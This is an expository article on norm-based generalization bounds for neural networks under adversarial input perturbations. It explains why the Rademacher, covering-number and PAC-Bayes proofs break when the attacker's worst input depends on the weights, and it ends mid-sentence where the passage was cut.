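# Norm-based generalization bounds under adversarial attack: Rademacher, covering-number and PAC-Bayes approaches and the assumptions they need

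## What norm-based generalization bounds are and what robustness asks of them

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. A norm-based bound for a neural network computes that limit from the sizes of the weight matrices instead of from the number of weights. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and a bound on the error rate based on the number of weights then exceeds 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can be higher than 1. Work on adversarial robustness assumes an attacker who may change each input slightly before the network classifies it. Since 2018, researchers have tried to prove norm-based bounds for the error under such attacks.

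The interest goes back to an experiment by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained a wide residual network, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, in which an attack searches at every step for a harmful small change to each training image, and the update lowers the loss on the changed images. The network fit the attacked training set almost perfectly but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images. It correctly classified about 87% of unmodified test images (the paper prints this figure as an error rate, evidently a slip), so most of the failure to generalize appeared only under attack. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same method gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with a small gap between training and test.

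The gap has narrowed since 2018. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it at about 20 percentage points, with roughly 80% robust accuracy on training data and 60% on test data. Their figures are based on models from 2020 and 2021, so newer training methods may do better.

Some of the gap comes from the data rather than from any particular network. Schmidt and colleagues studied two spherical Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions, one per class, with the noise level set so that a single example suffices for 99% ordinary accuracy. They proved that, against an attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, no learning method does appreciably better than chance until it has on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. A norm-based bound instead gives an upper limit on the gap, computed from the sample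 size and the trained weights.

### Gaps, norms and margins

Take $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, drawn independently from one distribution, with inputs in $d$ dimensions and of Euclidean length at most $B$. The network has $L$ layers:

$$f(x)=W_L\,\rho(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x))).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative coordinate with zero, and the width $h$ is the largest number of units in a layer. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors (it is 1-Lipschitz), and it commutes with multiplication by a positive number. Most of the proofs below use these two facts. For a given loss, $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new example and $R_n(f)$ is the average loss on the sample. The generalization gap is $R(f)-R_n(f)$.

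Three matrix norms recur in these bounds. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector, the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\|W\|_{2,1}$ here is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, they equal 4, 5 and 7. For the $h\times h$ identity, they equal $1$, $\sqrt h$ and $h$, so a bound without an explicit width term can still depend on the width through its choice of norm. The product $\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$ is an upper bound on the factor by which the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

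A classifier outputs one score per class. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.5. The ramp loss with parameter $\gamma$ is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of $\gamma$ or more, and falls linearly in between, so with $\gamma=1$ this example has loss 0.5. The ramp loss is at least the error indicator and at most the indicator of "margin at most $\gamma$". It also changes gradually, while both indicators jump, and the proofs need this property. Margin bounds have the form $R_0(f)\le R_{n,\gamma}(f)+\text{(complexity)}$, where $R_0(f)$ is the error rate on new data and $R_{n,\gamma}(f)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$.

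The complexity term has to contain the weight norms. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this rescaling to show that a bound in $1/\gamma$ without norms cannot be valid, since rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small. In a bound that uses $\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\gamma$, the product of norms also grows tenfold, so the factor of 10 cancels.

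### Three ways to measure a class of functions

**Rademacher complexity.** Toss a coin for each training example to get a sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and see how well the best function in a class $\mathcal G$ can line up with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

A class that can match pure noise can also overfit. If $\mathcal G$ collects the losses of all networks under consideration, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class satisfies

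$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta=0.01$ the last term is about 0.02, so nearly everything hangs on $\mathfrak R_S$.

A simple example is the class of functions $x\mapsto wx$ on the real line with $|w|\le M$. The best $w$ is $M$ or $-M$, depending on the sign of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, where the $\sigma_i=\pm1$ are fair coin tosses, so the complexity is $\frac Mn\,\mathbb E|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i|$. For two points at $x=1$, the sum is $\pm2$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is $M/2$. In general, if every $|x_i|\le B$, the expectation is at most $\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\le B\sqrt n$, and the complexity is at most $MB/\sqrt n$. The same calculation works for vectors $w$ of length at most $M$ in any number of dimensions, and work on deep networks tries to recover a similar bound.

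The **covering number** $N(\zeta)$ of a function class is the fewest functions needed so that every member of the class lies within $\zeta$ of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. For $wx$ with $|w|\le M$ and $|x_i|\le B$, two functions differ by at most $|w-w'|B$, so a grid of $\lceil MB/\zeta\rceil$ values of $w$ is enough. For example, with $M=B=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the ten slopes $-0.9,-0.7,\dots,0.9$ are enough.

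Dudley's integral turns covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity. The idea is to reach each function through a chain of ever finer approximations. At each scale there are only finitely many possible steps, and the largest of $N$ random sums of typical size $\zeta$ grows only like $\zeta\sqrt{\ln N}$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a version for functions with values between 0 and 1, in a class that contains the zero function. In the distance used here it becomes

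$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G)\le\inf_{a>0}\Big(4a+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_a^1\sqrt{\ln N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta\Big).$$

For the functions $wx$ with $w$ and $x$ both in $[0,1]$, the covering number satisfies $N(\zeta)\le1/\zeta$. The integral from 0 to 1 is then at most $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.89$, which gives a bound of about $10.6/\sqrt n$. Direct calculation gives at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. The integral bound therefore has the right rate but is about 20 times too large, and the constants in the bounds that follow may also be loose.

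**PAC-Bayes.** Here the object of study is a random predictor. Fix a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data (the prior). After training, take the learned weights $w$ and add random noise $u$. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)$, the average log-ratio of the two densities, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from this version, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

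$$\mathbb E_u[R_0(f_{w+u})]\le\mathbb E_u[R_{n,0}(f_{w+u})]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}\delta\big)}{n-1}}.$$

For a single weight $w$, if the prior is a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation $s$ and the noise has the same spread, the divergence is $w^2/(2s^2)$. With $w=3$, $s=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the divergence is 4.5 and the last term of the bound is 0.12. Reducing $s$ to 0.1 raises the divergence to 450 and the term to 0.61. More noise shrinks this term but may make the predictor inaccurate, so the method gives smaller bounds for networks that tolerate noise in their weights.

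### Peeling off one layer at a time

Suppose $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$ for every layer and the network has one output. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bound the Rademacher complexity of an $L$-layer class by that of an $(L-1)$-layer class and repeat. Let $g$ be the network below the top layer. The best top row of length $M_L$ points along the vector it multiplies, so

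$$\mathbb E\sup\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iW_L\rho(g(x_i))\le M_L\,\mathbb E\sup_g\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\rho(g(x_i))\Big\|\le2M_L\,\mathbb E\sup_g\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ig(x_i)\Big\|.$$

The last step removes the ReLU by the contraction principle: passing outputs through a 1-Lipschitz function does not raise Rademacher complexity, except that the norm around the sum costs a factor of 2. At an inner layer the worst matrix puts its whole Frobenius budget into a single row, so a wide layer is no worse than one neuron and the width drops out. The result is of order

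$$2^{L-1}\,\frac{B\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 30 layers the factor in front is over 500 million, even if every $M_j$ equals 1.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed most of that factor by peeling inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$n\,\mathfrak R_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)\Big).$$

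Each peeling step still costs a factor of 2, but the factors now pile up under the logarithm and contribute only about $L\ln2/\lambda$. What remains at the bottom is the length of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ times $M=\prod_jM_j$. That length has mean at most $B\sqrt n$ and rarely strays far from its mean, which adds $MB\sqrt n+\lambda M^2B^2n/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ balances the two terms that contain it and leaves

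$$\mathfrak R_S\le\frac{B\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

At 30 layers the depth factor is now about 7.4.

The product of norms is harder to remove. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $B\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$ for the same class, so no bound that holds for all Frobenius-bounded networks can avoid it. They also show that a bound based on spectral norms alone must include a factor of $\sqrt h$. Under further restrictions they obtain a bound that does not depend on depth or width, at the slower rate $n^{-1/4}$, but only if the product of norms stays bounded as layers are added. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, the product is $2^L$, which grows exponentially with depth. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent bound that needs control of the Frobenius norm only in the first layer, and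 of the spectral norms in the rest. It builds on a class whose sample requirement is finite but exponential in the squared ratio of norm to accuracy.

### Covering a deep network

Bartlett and colleagues keep the spectral norms in the product and confine the other norm to a sum. Their margin bound, with logarithms hidden in $\tilde O$, is

$$R_0(f)\le R_{n,\gamma}(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

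One may also measure $W_i$ in the numerator from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for residual networks.

The proof first covers a single layer by Maurey sparsification. Take a point that is $a$ times a weighted average of $N$ vectors of length at most 1. Draw $k$ of those vectors at random, with the weights as probabilities, then average them and multiply by $a$. The result equals the point in expectation, and its expected squared error is at most $a^2/k$, so at least one such $k$-term average lies within $a/\sqrt k$ of the point. There are at most $N^k$ of these averages, and they form a cover at scale $\zeta=a/\sqrt k$ whose log-size is about $(a/\zeta)^2\ln N$. With $a=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and the 2,000 signed coordinate directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, the log-size is about 760. In a million dimensions it is about 1,450, which is less than double. For a network layer,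 the vectors are matrices with one rescaled column of the data, and $a$ becomes the size of the data matrix times $\|W\|_{2,1}$.

Next the cover passes through the layers. Let $X_i$ hold the outputs of layer $i$ on all $n$ training inputs, and let $\hat X_i$ be their stand-ins from the cover. With $\hat W_{i+1}$ chosen so that $\hat W_{i+1}\hat X_i$ is within $\epsilon_{i+1}$ of $W_{i+1}\hat X_i$,

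$$\|X_{i+1}-\hat X_{i+1}\|\le\|W_{i+1}\|_2\,\|X_i-\hat X_i\|+\epsilon_{i+1}.$$

Each later layer can stretch an error made in an earlier one by up to its spectral norm, so the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The sizes of the layer covers multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives the sum. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to make that sum as small as possible. Dudley's integral then converts the covering bound into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

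In experiments with the image classifier AlexNet, Bartlett and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms kept growing after the excess test error had levelled off, and that dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Training on random labels produced visibly smaller normalized margins than training on true labels. The bound therefore reflects how difficult the task is, though this is a weaker property than being numerically small.

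### Noise in the weights

The PAC-Bayes route of Neyshabur and colleagues reaches a similar bound with less machinery. A first lemma gets rid of the random predictor. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise $u$ changes no score by $\gamma/4$ or more on any allowed input. Differences between two scores then move by less than $\gamma/2$. An error of $f_w$ must show up as a margin below $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network, and a noisy margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example means that $f_w$ itself had a margin below $\gamma$ there. So

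$$R_0(f_w)\le R_{n,\gamma}(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}\delta}{n-1}}.$$

How much noise is allowed? The weight perturbation lemma answers that. If noise $U_i$ on layer $i$ satisfies $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/L$, then for every input of length at most $B$

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2\le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two networks after layer $i$. At the next layer, the noisy matrix stretches $\Delta_i$ by a factor of at most $\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2$, and the noise acting on the clean signal adds at most $\|U_{i+1}\|_2\,B\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2$. The condition on the noise limits the extra stretching to a factor of $1+1/L$ per layer, and $(1+1/L)^L\le e$. For a two-layer network with both weights equal to 1 and input 1, noise of 0.1 on each weight moves the output from 1 to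 1.21, a change of 0.21, while the lemma's bound is 0.54.

The rest is a choice of noise level. Because the ReLU commutes with positive scaling, one can rebalance the layers so that all have the same spectral norm $\beta$ without changing the function. A Gaussian $h\times h$ matrix with entries of standard deviation $s$ has spectral norm of order at most $s\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}$ with the required probability, so the lemma allows $s$ of order $\gamma/(LB\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)})$. The prior must not depend on the trained weights, so the proof runs over a grid of guesses for $\beta$ and pays a small logarithmic price. Inserting $\mathrm{KL}\le\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2/(2s^2)$ gives

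$$R_0(f)\le R_{n,\gamma}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

Up to logarithms, the PAC-Bayes bound is never tighter than the covering bound, because $\|W\|_{2,1}\le\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$. The peeling bound is harder to compare with these two. The table gives the factor that multiplies $B/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ in two extreme cases, ignoring logarithms. All matrices are $h\times h$ with spectral norm 1.

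| Method | Orthogonal matrices | Rank-one matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Peeling, after Golowich and colleagues | $\sqrt L\,h^{L/2}$ | $\sqrt L$ |
| Spectral covering | $L^{3/2}h$ | $L^{3/2}$ to $L^{3/2}\sqrt h$ |
| PAC-Bayes | $L^{3/2}h$ | $L^{3/2}\sqrt h$ |

For ten orthogonal layers of width 100, peeling gives a factor of about $3\times10^{10}$ and the other two give about 3,000. For rank-one layers, peeling gives the smallest factor of the three. A bound that counts parameters has a factor of about $Lh$, here 1,000, so none of the three improves on counting for orthogonal weights. Neyshabur and colleagues note that norm-based guarantees can beat parameter counts only where the weights have some structure, such as low rank or many near-zero rows. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the remaining looseness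 to adding equal noise to all weights, although trained networks are far more sensitive to some weights than to others.

### What changes when an attacker moves the input

The perturbation set of an input $x$ contains everything the attacker may substitute for it, usually the ball $\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x':\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$. With $p=\infty$ the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$; with $p=2$ the whole change has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. The robust loss is the largest loss in that set,

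$$\ell^{\mathrm{rob}}(f;x,y)=\max_{x'\in\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ is the expected robust loss on new data, and $R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ is the average robust loss on the sample. Their difference is the robust generalization gap. The robust margin is the smallest margin in $\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x)$, and it is positive exactly when the network classifies every point of the set correctly.

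For a deep network nobody has a formula for the maximum, so experimenters approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step,

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big),$$

which would be the worst change in the $\ell_\infty$ ball if the loss were linear in $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one returns to the nearest point of the ball:

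$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

Any attack finds a point in the ball but perhaps not the worst one, so it can only underestimate the robust loss. The 47% from 2018, which Schmidt and colleagues measured with PGD, is therefore an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that a theorem about one named attack is similarly limited as a guarantee, because attackers improve. Some bounds in this literature concern a surrogate loss, which replaces the robust loss in the analysis and has no inner maximum. One example is the loss at the FGSM point.

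A large enough ordinary margin guarantees a positive robust margin, because moving an input by Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ changes the margin by at most $2\varepsilon\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$. But in a deep network the product of spectral norms can be so large that hardly any training image has the required margin. Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and saw 5.86% of labels flip among the 100 images with the lowest margins, against 0.04% at high margins. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack, though.

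The general theory is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Robust losses are functions of $(x,y)$ like any others, so the Rademacher theorem applies to them unchanged. With losses between 0 and 1 and probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network in the class $\mathcal F$,

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}}=\{\ell^{\mathrm{rob}}(f;\cdot):f\in\mathcal F\}.$$

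The quantity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

A small example has two training points, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, both with label $+1$, the classifiers $wx$ with $|w|\le M$, and minus the margin $ywx$ as the loss. The attacker can lower each margin by $\varepsilon|w|$. Without an attack, the largest sign-weighted average loss over $w$ is $0,0,M,M$ for the four equally likely sign patterns, which averages to $M/2$. With the attack, one of the zeros becomes $\varepsilon M$, and the average rises to $M/2+\varepsilon M/4$.

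Standard norm-based bounds for deep networks do not carry over directly to attacked inputs, because the peeling and covering recursions hold the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ fixed while the weights vary, and the worst input in $\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x_i)$ changes with the weights. The larger input norm is easy to accommodate. Under a Euclidean attack, the bound $B$ on input length becomes $B+\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change each of $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$, which adds up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to the Euclidean length, or about 1.7 at the common CIFAR-10 setting of $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $d=3072$.

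## Why the standard proofs fail when the attacker picks the input

The Rademacher theorem applies to robust losses only when they are bounded, and the usual training loss may not be. Expressing the bound in terms of weight norms is harder, because the peeling, covering and PAC-Bayes arguments each fail at a different step once the worst input depends on the weights.

### What carries over, provided the loss is bounded

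Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and $C$. The largest loss in a perturbation set then lies between 0 and $C$ too, so replacing one training example changes the average robust loss by at most $C/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which controls functions that depend only a little on each of their independent arguments, needs nothing more. In their work on adversarial Rademacher complexity, Xiao and colleagues give the result in this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

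$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality needs a finite upper bound $C$ on the loss, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, $\ln\big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j(x)-f_y(x)}\big)$, which is unbounded. With two classes and a margin of $-m$, this loss exceeds $m$. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 changes the margin to $-10m$, so if the hypothesis class doesn't restrict the weights, $C$ is infinite and the inequality is vacuous.

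Limits on the weights make $C$ finite but not small. Let $\|W_j\|_2\le M_j$, and let a Euclidean attack of radius $\varepsilon$ act on inputs of length at most $B$. The vector of scores then has length at most $A=(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j$, and two scores differ by at most $\sqrt2A$. Cross-entropy with $K$ classes is therefore at most $\ln K+\sqrt2A$, and some networks come close to this bound. For ten layers with $M_j=2$, $B+\varepsilon=1$ and $K=10$, the bound is about 1,450. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last term of the inequality is then about 32, while a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

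The ramp loss avoids this because it never exceeds 1, so the last term falls back to about 0.02. The ramp loss also never increases with the margin, so the attacker does best by making the margin as small as possible, and the robust ramp loss is the ramp loss of the robust margin. The resulting inequality bounds the robust error rate by the fraction of training examples with robust margin at most $\gamma$, plus the complexity term. It holds for every network in the class, however it was found, so the network may still have been trained on cross-entropy. The weight norms still appear in the complexity term, divided by $\gamma$, because the ramp loss can change at a rate of $1/\gamma$.

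PAC-Bayes margin bounds avoid the problem in much the same way. They count the examples whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$, so each example has a loss of 0 or 1.

Two more steps of the standard proofs still work under attack. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a loss $\phi(yf(x))$ that never increases in $yf(x)$, the robust loss is $\phi\big(\min_{x'}yf(x')\big)$, where $x'$ ranges over the perturbation set. If $\phi$ is Lipschitz, the contraction principle bounds the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss class by the Lipschitz constant times that of the class of worst-case scores $\min_{x'}yf(x')$. Dudley's integral also still applies, since it accepts the covering numbers of any class. The complexity of the worst-case scores must still be bounded, and the minimum makes that difficult.

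### Nearby weights, distant attacks

Let $x^*(f)$ be the point in the perturbation set where the network $f$ does worst. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ with correct label $+1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this point is $x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, because the attacker shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The shift depends only on the signs of the weights, so flipping the sign of a tiny weight moves $x^*(f)$ as far as flipping the sign of a large one.

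Take two weight vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image:

$$w=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta),\qquad w'=(1,-\eta,\dots,-\eta),\qquad\eta=10^{-4}.$$

The two weight vectors are about 0.011 apart. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, their worst inputs differ by $2\varepsilon$ in 3,071 coordinates, so those inputs are about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. As $\eta$ shrinks, the distance between the weight vectors goes to zero, but the distance between their worst inputs stays at about 3.5.

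The worst-case scores are much more stable. If $x=0$, the lowest score is $-\varepsilon(1+3071\eta)$, or about $-0.041$, for both vectors. A crude comparison would first change the weights at a fixed input, then move the input from one worst point to the other. It would bound the effect of the second step using the greatest rate at which the score can change. That bound is about 3.5, although the true difference in worst-case scores is zero, and no refinement of the weights reduces it. Later proofs for deep networks avoid this problem by comparing both networks at one carefully chosen input, an intermediate adversarial example.

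The problem does not depend on weights close to zero. Consider the two-layer network

$$f(x)=-a\,\rho(x)-b\,\rho(-x)$$

on the real line, with $x=0$, label $+1$ and attack radius $\varepsilon$. At $x'=\varepsilon$ the score is $-a\varepsilon$, and at $x'=-\varepsilon$ it is $-b\varepsilon$. With $b=1$, the worst input is $\varepsilon$ for $a=1.01$ and $-\varepsilon$ for $a=0.99$. The first layer is the same in both cases. Only the top layer has changed, by 0.02, and the attack has moved to the other end of the interval.

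### Layer peeling

Peeling bounds the complexity of $L$-layer networks by that of $(L-1)$-layer networks. Take all labels to be $+1$ to keep the formulas short, and write $f=W_L\rho(g)$, where $g$ is the network below the top layer and $\|W_L\|_F\le M_L$. Under attack the argument begins as usual:

$$\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i^*(f))=\mathbb E\sup_{W_L,g}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iW_L\rho\big(g(x_i^*(W_L,g))\big)$$

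$$\le M_L\,\mathbb E\sup_{W_L,g}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\rho\big(g(x_i^*(W_L,g))\big)\Big\|.$$

The equality expands $f$, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. In the standard proof, $W_L$ no longer appears after this step, but here $x_i^*$ still depends on it because the attacker uses the whole network to choose $x_i^*$.

The next line of the standard proof removes the ReLU and recognizes the complexity of the $(L-1)$-layer class. To do the same under attack, one would need

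$$\mathbb E\sup_g\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,g(x_i^*(g))\Big\|,$$

with each $g$ evaluated at the input that is worst for $g$ itself. The expression at hand has $g$ evaluated at the input that is worst for $f$. Xiao and colleagues locate the failure at exactly this substitution, and the two-layer example shows that the points can really differ: nothing in the first layer determines whether the attacker goes to $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. (A hidden layer with several outputs does not even have a worst input until someone specifies what the attacker wants from it.) The argument that the worst inner matrix puts its whole budget into one row also needs fixed inputs, since moving the budget would move the attack. Peeling inside an exponential, which tamed the depth factor in the standard bound, relies on the same recursion and stops at the same place.

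Could one forget how the inputs arose and let each $x_i'$ range freely over its perturbation set? That does give a valid upper bound, but one that is far too large. The free inputs could then respond to the random signs $\sigma_i$, which a real attacker never sees. For linear scores with $\|w\|_2\le M$ and a Euclidean attack, the resulting complexity is

$$M\Big(\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_2+\varepsilon\Big).$$

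The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but $M\varepsilon$ does not depend on $n$. A useful proof has to account for how the attack depends on the network.

### Covering layer by layer

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, divide the standard covering-number proof into a cover for one layer, an induction over layers and Dudley's integral. Only Dudley's integral carries over directly to the adversarial setting.

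The standard covering argument fails even for one layer. Maurey sparsification covers the possible values of $WX$, where $X$ holds the inputs to the layer, with one finite list of averages built from $X$. Under attack the data matrix becomes $X^*(W)$, so each $W$ has its own list.

The induction over layers has a further problem. In simplified form, the standard inequality is

$$\ln N(\zeta)\le\sum_{i=1}^L\ \sup_{W_1,\dots,W_{i-1}}\ln N\big(\{W_iX_{i-1}\},\epsilon_i\big),$$

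where $X_{i-1}$ is the output of layer $i-1$ on the training inputs and $\epsilon_i$ is the error permitted at layer $i$. The supremum runs over the earlier weights only, because they determine $X_{i-1}$. Once the attacker has chosen the inputs, $X_{i-1}$ depends also on $W_i,\dots,W_L$, including the very matrix that the cover is supposed to approximate.

In the two-layer example, the hidden layer outputs $(\varepsilon,0)$ when the attacker picks $\varepsilon$ and $(0,\varepsilon)$ when the attacker picks $-\varepsilon$. A cover of the top layer built for the hidden output $(\varepsilon,0)$ depends only on $a$, so it would treat the networks with $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ as identical, although their worst-case scores are $-\varepsilon$ and $-3\varepsilon$.

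### Noise in the weights under attack

The standard PAC-Bayes argument needs random noise $u$ that, with probability at least one half, changes no score by $\gamma/4$ or more. The direct robust version compares each network at its own worst input, so it needs a bound on

$$\big\|f_{w+u}(x^*(f_{w+u}))-f_w(x^*(f_w))\big\|_2.$$

In their PAC-Bayes work, Xiao and colleagues call this quantity the robust weight perturbation and suspect that it has no reasonable general bound without further assumptions.

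The perturbation lemma tracks the difference between the clean and the noisy network from layer to layer. That difference starts at zero, because both networks receive the same $x$. Under a Euclidean attack it can start at $2\varepsilon$, the diameter of the ball, and the layers may stretch it by the product of their spectral norms. If $U_i$ is the noise on layer $i$ and satisfies the lemma's size condition, the best the lemma can then offer is

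$$e(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_i\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}+2\varepsilon\prod_i\|W_i\|_2.$$

Reducing the noise shrinks only the first term. If the second term alone reaches $\gamma/4$, no noise level passes the test and the proof gives no bound. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a product of norms of 1,000, the second term is 200, so the margin would have to exceed 800 for the proof to work.

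The scores at the worst input can jump when the weights change only slightly. For example, suppose a one-layer classifier on the real line has score $0$ for the correct class and scores $ax$ and $-x$ for the other two, and the attacker can move the input $x=0$ by at most $\varepsilon$. For $a=1+\tau$, with small $\tau>0$, the worst input is $\varepsilon$, with scores $(0,(1+\tau)\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$. For $a=1-\tau$, the worst input is $-\varepsilon$, with scores $(0,-(1-\tau)\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$. The second and third scores each change by $2\varepsilon$, however small $\tau$ is. The robust margin changes by only $\tau\varepsilon$, from $-(1+\tau)\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$, so it is a better quantity to track than the scores.

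### Counting error patterns instead of measuring norms

The VC dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines an adversarial VC dimension by counting patterns of robust errors instead, and derives a sample bound from it. For linear classifiers with an offset, this dimension is $d+1$, the same as without an attacker, but the paper gives no way to compute it for ReLU networks. The adversarial VC dimension can be arbitrarily large even when the ordinary one is at most 1. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows this by taking $m$ points with disjoint perturbation sets and building, for each subset of them, a classifier that errs near each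 point in the subset, at a location that no other classifier uses. The robust errors of this class form all $2^m$ patterns. The construction needs more than $2^{m-1}$ locations in each perturbation set, which suggests limiting each set to $k$ points. With this limit, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) obtains a sample requirement that grows like $k\log k$ times the VC dimension. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) bounds the VC dimension of the robust losses with only a logarithmic dependence on $k$. Both bounds are infinite for an 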